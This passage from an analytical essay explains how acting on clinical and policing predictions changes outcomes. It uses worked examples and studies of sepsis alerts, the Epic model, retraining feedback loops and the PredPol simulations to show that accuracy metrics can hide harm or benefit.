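But registries are slow and expensive, and they have to begin early. Since 1992, two decades after American doctors stopped prescribing DES in pregnancy, the National Cancer Institute has led a study of more than 21,000 affected mothers, daughters and sons. Many other people can no longer find out whether they were exposed, because the medical records are gone. Even a large study may be too small for a rare harm. White and colleagues cite a follow-up of 4,822 exposed daughters with only four cases of the cancer. They also note that reports to a specialised registry fell after a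 privacy law took effect in 2003. A registry for a clinical model would have to store which version scored each patient, the score and what the doctor did next. It would need funding long after the developer had withdrawn that version.

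## When clinicians act on a score and change the outcome

Hospitals use risk scores so that staff will treat some patients differently. If the extra treatment works, many flagged patients stay well, contrary to the score's prediction. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that investigators can attribute harm to the model. A patient's outcome depends on how ill the patient was and what the staff did, and the staff may have acted because of the score.

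Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a model predicts that a patient is likely to return to hospital soon after going home, so a nurse arranges follow-up care and the patient stays at home, which makes the prediction self-defeating. In the second, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, so doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction was self-fulfilling if treatment would have saved the patient, but the hospital can't tell from its records whether it would have. Both effects can appear as soon as a hospital starts using a model, even if nobody retrains it.

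### An accurate score that looks inaccurate

In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 patients and a score that flags 1,000 of them. If staff ignored the score, 300 of the flagged patients and 100 of the other 9,000 would deteriorate. Instead, staff treat every flagged patient, which keeps 180 of the 300 from deteriorating.

| | If staff ignore the score | If staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
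| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 300 | 120 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The hospital sees only the right-hand column, where 88% of the alerts look false, although 30% of the flagged patients were in real danger. A more effective treatment would make the score look even worse. If it had saved 270 patients instead of 180, the positive predictive value would have been 3% instead of 12%.

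Nurses may then decide that most alerts are false and stop responding. If they do, another 180 patients deteriorate and the positive predictive value rises back to 30%. Someone who monitored only accuracy would record this as an improvement.

A useless score could produce the same figures. Suppose a second hospital's score flags 1,000 patients, of whom only 120 would have deteriorated without treatment, and the treatment helps none of them. Another 100 patients deteriorate without being flagged. The two hospitals record identical figures, although the first has saved 180 people and the second has saved nobody.

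They could tell the difference if they knew how many patients deteriorated before the hospitals started using the score. In the first hospital the number fell from 400 to 220, while in the second it was 220 all along. But this comparison works only if nothing else changed at the same time, an assumption that was also the weak point of the San Diego study of COMPOSER.

### A harmful policy that makes a score look better

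The opposite case is worse, because nothing in the record shows a problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival.

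Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped and still treats those who gain little.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the centre gave everyone radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survived. Without it, 70 of the first group would still survive, but only 30 of the second.

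| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: survive / die | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| Fast-growing: survive / die | 50 / 50 | 30 / 70 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |

To calculate the AUC, pair every survivor with every patient who died, counting ties as half. Under the old policy there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The survivor had the slow-growing tumour and the other patient the fast-growing one in 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs. Both had the same kind of tumour in 70 × 30 + 50 × 50 = 4,600 pairs. So

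AUC before = (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600 = 0.60

Under the new policy there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, or 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 70 × 70 = 4,900 of them correctly and ties on 70 × 30 + 30 × 70 = 4,200, so

AUC after = (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70

The model's discrimination has improved even though twenty more people have died and it ranks the patients the same as before. If the centre had treated only the fast-growing tumours, it would have spared half its patients the side effects, and survival would have stayed at 60% and the AUC at 0.60.

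Doctors use scores this way in small cell lung cancer, an example given by van Amsterdam and colleagues. The Manchester score and others like it are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The doctors may well be right that it would be futile. But once they stop treating these patients, most will die as predicted whether or not treatment would have helped, so later records can't show whether the doctors were right.

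### When a rise in AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this can happen. In their set-up, each patient has one feature X, such as whether a tumour grows slowly or quickly, and an outcome Y, both of which are either 0 or 1. The model's prediction f(X) is the probability that Y = 1, and the hospital treats a patient only if f(X) is above some threshold λ.

They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it concerns the model's measured accuracy rather than any one patient. They call a model harmful to a group if that group's average outcome gets worse under the new policy.

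Their main theorem assumes that the hospital gave the treatment to everyone or no one before adopting the model, that it treats only one of the two groups afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling, and these models are not isolated exceptions.

The proof depends on only one group's treatment changing, which means only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC then rises if the gap between the two groups widens and falls if the gap narrows. A gap can widen because the better-off group improves or because the worse-off group declines, and the AUC is the same either way. To tell which happened, someone has to know whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. This gives eight cases, listed in the table below with the reason for each.

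| Treated now | Treated before | AUC | What has happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outlook | Everyone | Rises | Poor-outlook group loses treatment and does worse | Harm |
| Good outlook | Everyone | Falls | Poor-outlook group loses treatment and does better | Benefit |
| Good outlook | No one | Rises | Good-outlook group gains treatment and does better | Benefit |
| Good outlook | No one | Falls | Good-outlook group gains treatment and does worse | Harm |
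| High risk | Everyone | Rises | Low-risk group loses treatment and does better | Benefit |
| High risk | Everyone | Falls | Low-risk group loses treatment and does worse | Harm |
| High risk | No one | Rises | High-risk group gains treatment and does worse | Harm |
| High risk | No one | Falls | High-risk group gains treatment and does better | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is the first row, and the early-warning score that saved 180 patients resembles the last.

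Suppose a treatment helps everyone, and a hospital gives it only to high-risk patients. The AUC falls whether the hospital used to treat nobody, in which case high-risk patients now do better, or everybody, in which case low-risk patients now do worse. The model's accuracy on past patients doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the AUC falls in both however well the model ranked patients before the hospital used it.

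Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found in simulations that harmful self-fulfilling models don't require unusual conditions. Such models appeared with moderate treatment effects, and also when the treatment helped both groups about equally. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, which a hospital would normally welcome.

Their second theorem concerns calibration. If a model is calibrated on the old data, then for each group

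f(x) = probability that Y = 1 under the old treatment policy

If it is also calibrated after deployment, then

f(x) = probability that Y = 1 under the new treatment policy

Both can be true only if the two probabilities are equal. So for each group, either the hospital has not changed the treatment or the treatment makes no difference. If a model is perfectly calibrated before and after, using it has not changed patients' outcomes, at least through this treatment. This is a problem for anyone who treats steady calibration as a sign that a model is working well.

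The result is weaker outside this simple set-up, which has only two groups, each with its own prediction. In a real hospital, many different patients share a predicted risk of 30%, and calibration depends only on their average outcome. A model could help some of them and harm others while the average stays at 30%.

A calibration check would have exposed the radiotherapy policy, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. It would also have raised an alarm about the successful early-warning score if that score had predicted a 30% risk for the patients it flagged and only 12% deteriorated. The direction of the error helps distinguish harm from benefit, but only if the hospital can assume that nothing else changed. Updating the model, the usual remedy, is also dangerous. If the centre updates its model to predict 30% survival, the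 model is well calibrated again, but the patients still go without radiotherapy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the setting simple. Their analysis does not cover features with more than two values, policies without a sharp threshold, or hospitals that already treated some patients and not others, all of which they leave to later work. It also does not cover harm to groups that the model's inputs fail to distinguish. They used no patient data, and they recommend the eight-row table only for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model. The theorems still show that steady or improving accuracy is not by itself evidence of safety. The monitoring guidance they reviewed from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency deals mainly with predictive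 performance.

### Whether the Epic model told doctors anything new

Sepsis is the best place to look for these effects in practice because hospitals use sepsis alerts widely. The theorem's first assumption also fails here, since doctors were already treating many patients with sepsis before any alert arrived.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's own figures. At the alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays yet missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the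 flagged patients had sepsis.

That is the same positive predictive value as in the imaginary hospital where the score saved 180 patients, but successful treatment doesn't explain the Epic model's results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it might, because a low AUC after deployment can be a sign of benefit. However, according to a later Michigan paper, the study's researchers had left out the stays in which alerts could have reached staff, so the alerts can't have prevented sepsis in the flagged patients they studied. Successful treatment of flagged patients also couldn't account for the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model never flagged.

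Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise about when sepsis began, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The timing matters because an alert is useful only if it arrives before doctors have recognized the sepsis themselves.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time counting fewer of its predictions. The strictest test counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, because any of these orders suggests that they already suspected sepsis.

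| Predictions counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row the model does no better than chance. About 4.9% of the stays involved sepsis, so a hospital that flagged patients at random would also have been right about 5% of the time.

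This is probably because the model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the patient's score goes up. The doctor is often right, so the model looks accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from its alert. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria.

Some of the drop occurs simply because less information is available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, more than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 might have happened to any model.

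The hospital was using the model during this study, so some alerts may have changed patients' outcomes, but the study was not designed to measure that effect. Kamran and colleagues think it was small, because the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly between the two groups, and because an earlier study without alerts had reached a similar result. Their reasoning is sound but the evidence is indirect. Their strictest test also cannot remove the effect of later treatment. If the model flagged a patient early and doctors treated the infection before it became sepsis, the prediction still counts as a false alarm. The model may therefore have predicted sepsis slightly better than an AUC of 0.47 suggests.

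### When the alert changes the diagnosis

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to interpret than the first version's logistic regression, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the new version seems to have fixed the main fault of the old one. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

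The alerts were live during this study, so the predictions could also have been self-fulfilling in a different way. Researchers usually can't examine hundreds of thousands of patients to see who had sepsis, so they apply a rule to the records. The rule used here counts a patient as having sepsis if there is evidence of organ dysfunction and the doctor suspected an infection, as shown by a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics can therefore cause a patient with organ dysfunction to be recorded as having sepsis.

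Suppose the model flags 100 patients whose organs are failing for some reason other than infection. Without the alert, doctors would order cultures and antibiotics for 20 of them as a precaution. The alert makes doctors more cautious, so they order them for 50. The record now contains 50 correct predictions instead of 20, although none of the patients has sepsis and 30 received antibiotics because of the alert.

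Wong, Currey and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they give two reasons to doubt that the effect was large. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, and doctors at all four health systems were already used to alerts from the first version. The second reason seems weaker, because the old alerts could have been inflating the rate of recorded sepsis for years.

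It also complicates the comparison of the two versions. The new version did better at every site, but only its alerts reached the doctors, while the old version ran in the background. Any effect of the alerts on the diagnosis would have favoured the new version.

A silent test, in which clinicians don't see the scores, avoids this problem. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently for almost six months, covering 198,494 visits at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89 under a similar rule for sepsis, well within the range from the four systems with live alerts. The hospitals and patients differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the alerts did not create most of the new version's apparent accuracy.

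Dutta and colleagues also repeated the Michigan test. The AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test. In nearly half of the Michigan sepsis cases, a lactate test was the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, so the lactate cutoff is probably the harder and more relevant standard.

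Changes in diagnosis can also make an alert appear to save lives. In a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. Dutta and colleagues, who describe the study, warn that staff who are looking out for sepsis may also find milder cases. If a hospital records 100 cases a year and 20 of those patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then recognise another 50 mild cases a year, and 2 of those patients die, the rate falls to about 15% without anyone having been saved. Counting deaths among all patients would avoid this problem, but sepsis deaths would be a small part of the total.

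### Comparing patients whose doctors responded

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed another system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS). Scientific American reports that about 2,000 health care providers at five sites used it over two years, and that the lead researcher, Suchi Saria, founded the company behind it. The main study of patient outcomes, by Adams, Henry and colleagues in 2022, followed patients while the system was in use. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics.

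Adams and colleagues compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 19%. A companion study by Henry and colleagues found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, a far higher share than at Duke. Prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order almost two hours earlier.

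These results are consistent with TREWS saving lives, but every patient in the comparison had an alert. The study compares quick responses with slow ones, so it provides much less evidence about what would have happened without the system. Doctors also don't choose at random which alerts to answer quickly. Imagine 1,000 flagged patients with sepsis, 600 with clear symptoms and 400 with puzzling ones. Suppose 10% of the first group and 20% of the second will die no matter how anyone responds to the alert.

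| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms | 500 patients, 50 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Puzzling symptoms | 100 patients, 20 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| Death rate | 11.7% | 17.5% |

In this case, the alert has saved nobody, yet patients whose doctors confirmed it die less often. Statistical adjustment removes the difference if the records show which patients had puzzling symptoms, but often only the doctor at the bedside knows. Doctors might also hurry to the patients who look closest to death, and then the study would understate the alert's benefit.

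*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a study of cardiac arrest alerts, has the same weakness. The software flagged 2,906 patients on general wards. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of these patients (about 15) had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest (about 31). A patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert might count among the rest only because staff had not yet had time to respond. A dozen such patients would account for most of the gap.

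### Trials of sepsis alerts

In a randomised trial, whether doctors see an alert does not depend on how ill their patients are. The largest such trial for sepsis is *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, which covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and about 60,000 patients. At first the alert ran on every ward but was hidden from staff. Every two months the researchers made it visible on five more wards, in random order. Patients on wards where staff could see the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93).

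This is much stronger evidence than a record of outcomes from wards that all have the alert. But more wards had the live alert in later months, and the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, through the worst of the pandemic, so the result depends partly on how well the researchers adjusted for changes over time. The wards also did more than display a message. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers trained clinicians on the alerts and expected them to acknowledge each one. The alert was a simple score that anyone can work out from three bedside signs, so the trial shows that a sepsis alert can save lives, but not whether any particular opaque model does.

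Smaller trials have mostly found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews one that randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with an early-warning flag and a message to a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours with standard care, and patients in the flag group spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the typical wait fell by only four minutes.

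Faster treatment does not guarantee fewer deaths, and most trials are too small to detect a difference in deaths. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, 23% of the 670 patients assigned to paging alerts received the recommended care for suspected sepsis, compared with 17% of the 707 patients without alerts. The death rate was 8.4% with alerts and 8.3% without. Detecting a 10% relative reduction in that rate would take about 16,500 patients in each group, according to the sample-size formula for rare harms, and this trial had about 700.

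The newest trial of AI in sepsis care tested feedback to doctors rather than a prediction. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Boussina, Allison and colleagues used a language model to check medical records against the American quality standard for sepsis and report back soon after treatment. Compliance with the standard was 83% with the feedback and 70% without it, according to Clinical Trials Arena. There was no significant change in deaths or admissions to intensive care, but the trial included only 301 patients.

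*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a plan for a better test of cardiac arrest alerts. The trial, at several hospitals, will switch on an AI alert in random order, so the comparison will no longer depend on which doctors chose to respond.

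## Feedback loops in models retrained on their own effects

Developers often retrain a model on recent records to keep it accurate. If staff have been acting on its predictions, those records partly reflect the model's own effects, and the next version learns from them. This feedback loop makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy, because investigators may have to trace a harm through several versions, each of which changed the data used to train the next, before they can attribute it to the model.

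Even a good model can start such a loop. When treatment succeeds, the model looks less accurate, and *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that a hospital may then update it even though it was working well.

### A calibrated model that doubles the risk

Suppose patients on a ward have a 10% risk of dying when no model is in use. Once there is a model, each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk, perhaps because doctors give up sooner on patients who seem likely to die. If the model predicts a risk of p, then

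real risk = 10% + 0.5p

The developers train the first version on old records, so it predicts 10%. Doctors respond, and the real risk rises to 15%. The developers notice that the model now underestimates the risk and retrain it to predict 15%, which raises the real risk to 17.5%, and so on.

At a second hospital, the risk without a model is 30%. Each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the real risk by half a point, because staff take more care of patients who seem to be in danger.

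| Version | First hospital: predicted | First hospital: real | Second hospital: predicted | Second hospital: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 22.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both hospitals end up with a perfectly calibrated model that predicts 20%, and further retraining changes nothing. Yet the risk has doubled at the first hospital and fallen by a third at the second. Staff can't tell which has happened unless they know what the risk would be without the model.

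Retraining also did harm at the second hospital. The first version overestimated the risk, but it kept staff alert, and the death rate would have stayed at 15% if the hospital had left that version alone. After retraining, the rate settled at 20%.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Using the model leads to a particular distribution of cases and outcomes, which they write as D(θ). The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the size of the model's error on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that its own use produces:

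PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining gives the same model.

At the first hospital, the model that predicts 20% is stable but not optimal. To see this, count a death as 1 and a survival as 0, and let the loss be the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction. If the real risk is r, the average loss is r − 2rp + p². Substituting r = 0.1 + 0.5p gives

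PR = 0.1 + 0.3p

The stable model therefore has a performative risk of 0.16, while a model that predicts 0% for everyone has the lowest possible risk, 0.10. This optimal model is badly calibrated because 10% of the patients still die, but under the stable model 20% die.

Low performative risk doesn't guarantee that patients do well either, since it measures only prediction error. If each point of predicted risk added 0.9 points of real risk, retraining would move the prediction from 10% to 19%, then 27.1%, and eventually 100%. The model would then correctly predict that every patient will die, so its performative risk would be zero.

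Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining settles down. Their condition uses three numbers. The first, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. They measure the shift by the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were piles of earth. The other two describe the loss: β limits how quickly its slope can change, and γ is its minimum curvature. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

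ε < γ / β

With the squared loss above, β and γ are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. At the first hospital, ε is 0.5, and each retraining halves the remaining distance to 20%. Roughly, retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to the model.

If outcomes respond strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case where the outcome never happens when the model predicts a risk of 50% or more and always happens when it predicts less. Retraining then swings the prediction between 0% and 100% forever, and every version is completely wrong. They also prove that retraining settles when outcomes respond weakly enough, but the proof requires curvature that a neural network's loss usually lacks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore reworks the theory in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

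Under similar conditions, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When ε is tiny, the two must be close. At the first hospital, however, this maximum is 100 percentage points, so the two models could be any distance apart.

Stability is attractive partly because it is easy to check. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that developers need only retrain a model on the data it produces and see whether it changes. To show that a model is optimal, developers would have to know how each alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. Neither check compares using the model with using no model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the theory of Perdomo and colleagues leaves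 out that case, so nobody can use it to define the effect of deployment.

### How a model could rule out a treatment

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a loop that could cut patients off from a treatment that might save them. The treatment is extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine oxygenates the blood of a patient whose lungs are failing. ECMO uses a lot of resources and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might decide not to offer it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%.

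A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, the hospital refuses ECMO to such patients, and they die. The developers then retrain the model on the new records, and its prediction for these patients drops to 0%.

The model is now perfectly calibrated for these patients, because it predicts that none will survive and none do. If better machines could save a third of them, the hospital's records wouldn't show it. Similarly, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Retraining has made the hospital's problem worse, because a slightly lower cut-off would have included these patients when their predicted survival was 9%, but now that it is 0%, the hospital would have to abandon the cut-off to include them.

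The spiral depends on doctors following the rule strictly. If they sometimes gave ECMO to transplant patients anyway, or another hospital did so and published its results, the data would include some survivors. Balcarcel and colleagues also question the rule, because ECMO, like radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours, may help some patients at high risk of death.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

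Two teams have simulated retraining with real patients' records. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. In the simulation, a model predicts who will die, and doctors give those patients palliative care instead of treatment. If the model flags a patient who would have survived, that patient dies, and the death makes the prediction look correct in the records. The researchers then retrain the model on those records and repeat the cycle.

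At first the model wrongly flagged 20% of the patients who would have survived. After each update, the researchers reset its threshold so that this false-positive rate was again 20% in the records a hospital would have. But in those records, a wrong flag that led to a patient's death appeared as a correct prediction. On a separate group of patients with unaltered outcomes, the false-positive rate kept rising over dozens of updates, while the AUC hardly changed. The model still ranked patients in about the same order, but it flagged more and more of them.

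A model that the researchers updated every year did much better without the loop than one trained on the earliest records and never changed, but the updated model did worse when the loop was present. Refitting the model on only the previous year's records, which earlier research had recommended as a way to adapt quickly to change, was one of the worst methods.

Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model's first version would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. If all 180 died, the death rate would rise from 10% to 28%, which any hospital would notice. When the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, the false-positive rate rose more slowly, which would make the feedback loop harder to notice.

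Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, assumed the opposite, that acting on a correct warning sometimes saves the patient. They used records of 130,000 patients from hospitals in New York and Boston. For one test they divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths, and simulated its use in the next. In the mildest simulation, staff prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, and 1% of the patients it correctly classed as low risk died from neglect.

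The researchers set the model to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) fell from 44% to 27%, and its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after another retraining or two.

Neglect may explain much of this drop. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model correctly warns about 90 of them, saving 5% of those 90 changes four or five records. With a specificity of 44%, the model also correctly clears 396 of the 900 patients who would survive, and if 1% of those 396 die from neglect, another four records change. Because those four patients looked healthy, a model that has to catch 90% of deaths may need to flag many more people to include them. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect.

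Acting on one model's predictions can also distort the data used to train another. In the New York records, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed soon after a kidney injury. The researchers simulated a model that warned of kidney injuries, then trained a new model to predict deaths. When staff prevented half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted, the records contained 185 fewer deaths, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%. When staff prevented 5% of those injuries, the records contained only 18 fewer deaths, and specificity was 58%.

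When both models ran at once, treating a patient in response to one model's prediction could also make the other's out of date. This invalidated 259 of 23,053 predictions if staff acted on a tenth of the warnings, and 12,803 if they acted on three-quarters.

The two teams disagree about how well a hospital could repair its data. Adam and colleagues found that leaving every flagged patient out of the retraining data worked almost as well as removing exactly the false records. Vaid and colleagues recovered only part of the lost performance when they left out patients whose treatment the model had influenced. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), the published version of their study, concludes that no updating method seems to work in every case. It also suggests that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model, because otherwise nobody will know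 which patients to leave out.

Retraining can still improve a hospital's model. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining a model every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six years that included the pandemic. That study looked at changes over time in general, whereas Adam and Vaid built the model's influence into their data. A real hospital would face both kinds of change at once, and neither team measured how strong the loop is in practice.

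### Patrols that find crime where they look for it

Predictive policing can create a similar loop. The software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. Officers then find crimes in those places, and the new records make the same places look even more dangerous.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug use with drug arrests in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

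Lum and Isaac ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, to see where it would have sent officers on each day of 2011. It mostly selected places where police had already recorded a lot of drug crime. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that the software was predicting future policing rather than future crime.

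The researchers then added a feedback loop to the simulation. They assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted areas and other areas grew steadily. Oakland's police were not following these predictions, so the loop was only simulated.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, red and black. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. An area with more balls gets more patrols, which lead to more discoveries and more balls.

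If both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols can settle at almost any split, depending on the starting balls and early luck. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the second area approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues think it should get 52.4%, its share of the total crime.

The mathematics is correct, but this urn reaches its limit very slowly. The two sets of balls grow like savings at continuously compounded interest rates of 10% and 11%. If they start equal, the larger set has grown by a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, by the time it is nine times the size of the smaller. The loop is faster if old records drop out. If patrols in each half-year follow only the discoveries of the half-year before, the ratio grows by a tenth each round and reaches nine to one in about 23 rounds, or nearly 12 years.

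Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the records regardless of where the police are. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for where the patrols end up. The table shows its results for the two imaginary areas and for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates.

| | Proportional share for the busier area | Share using only discovered crimes | Share with equal weight on reported crimes |
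|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Two Oakland areas | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |

In these cases, residents' crime reports reduce a runaway loop to an error of about one to three percentage points, though Ensign and colleagues emphasise that the reports don't remove the error completely. This result depends on residents reporting crime at the true rate in both areas. We can infer little from it about drug offences, which often have no victim to report them.

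They propose correcting for this by discarding some of the discovered crimes. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, and police spend 90 days in one and 10 in the other. If they discover a crime on one day in ten, they record nine crimes in the first area and one in the second. Discarding 90% of the first area's records and 10% of the second's leaves an average of 0.9 crimes in each. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this brought patrols close to the proportional split, though the results varied a lot from run to run.

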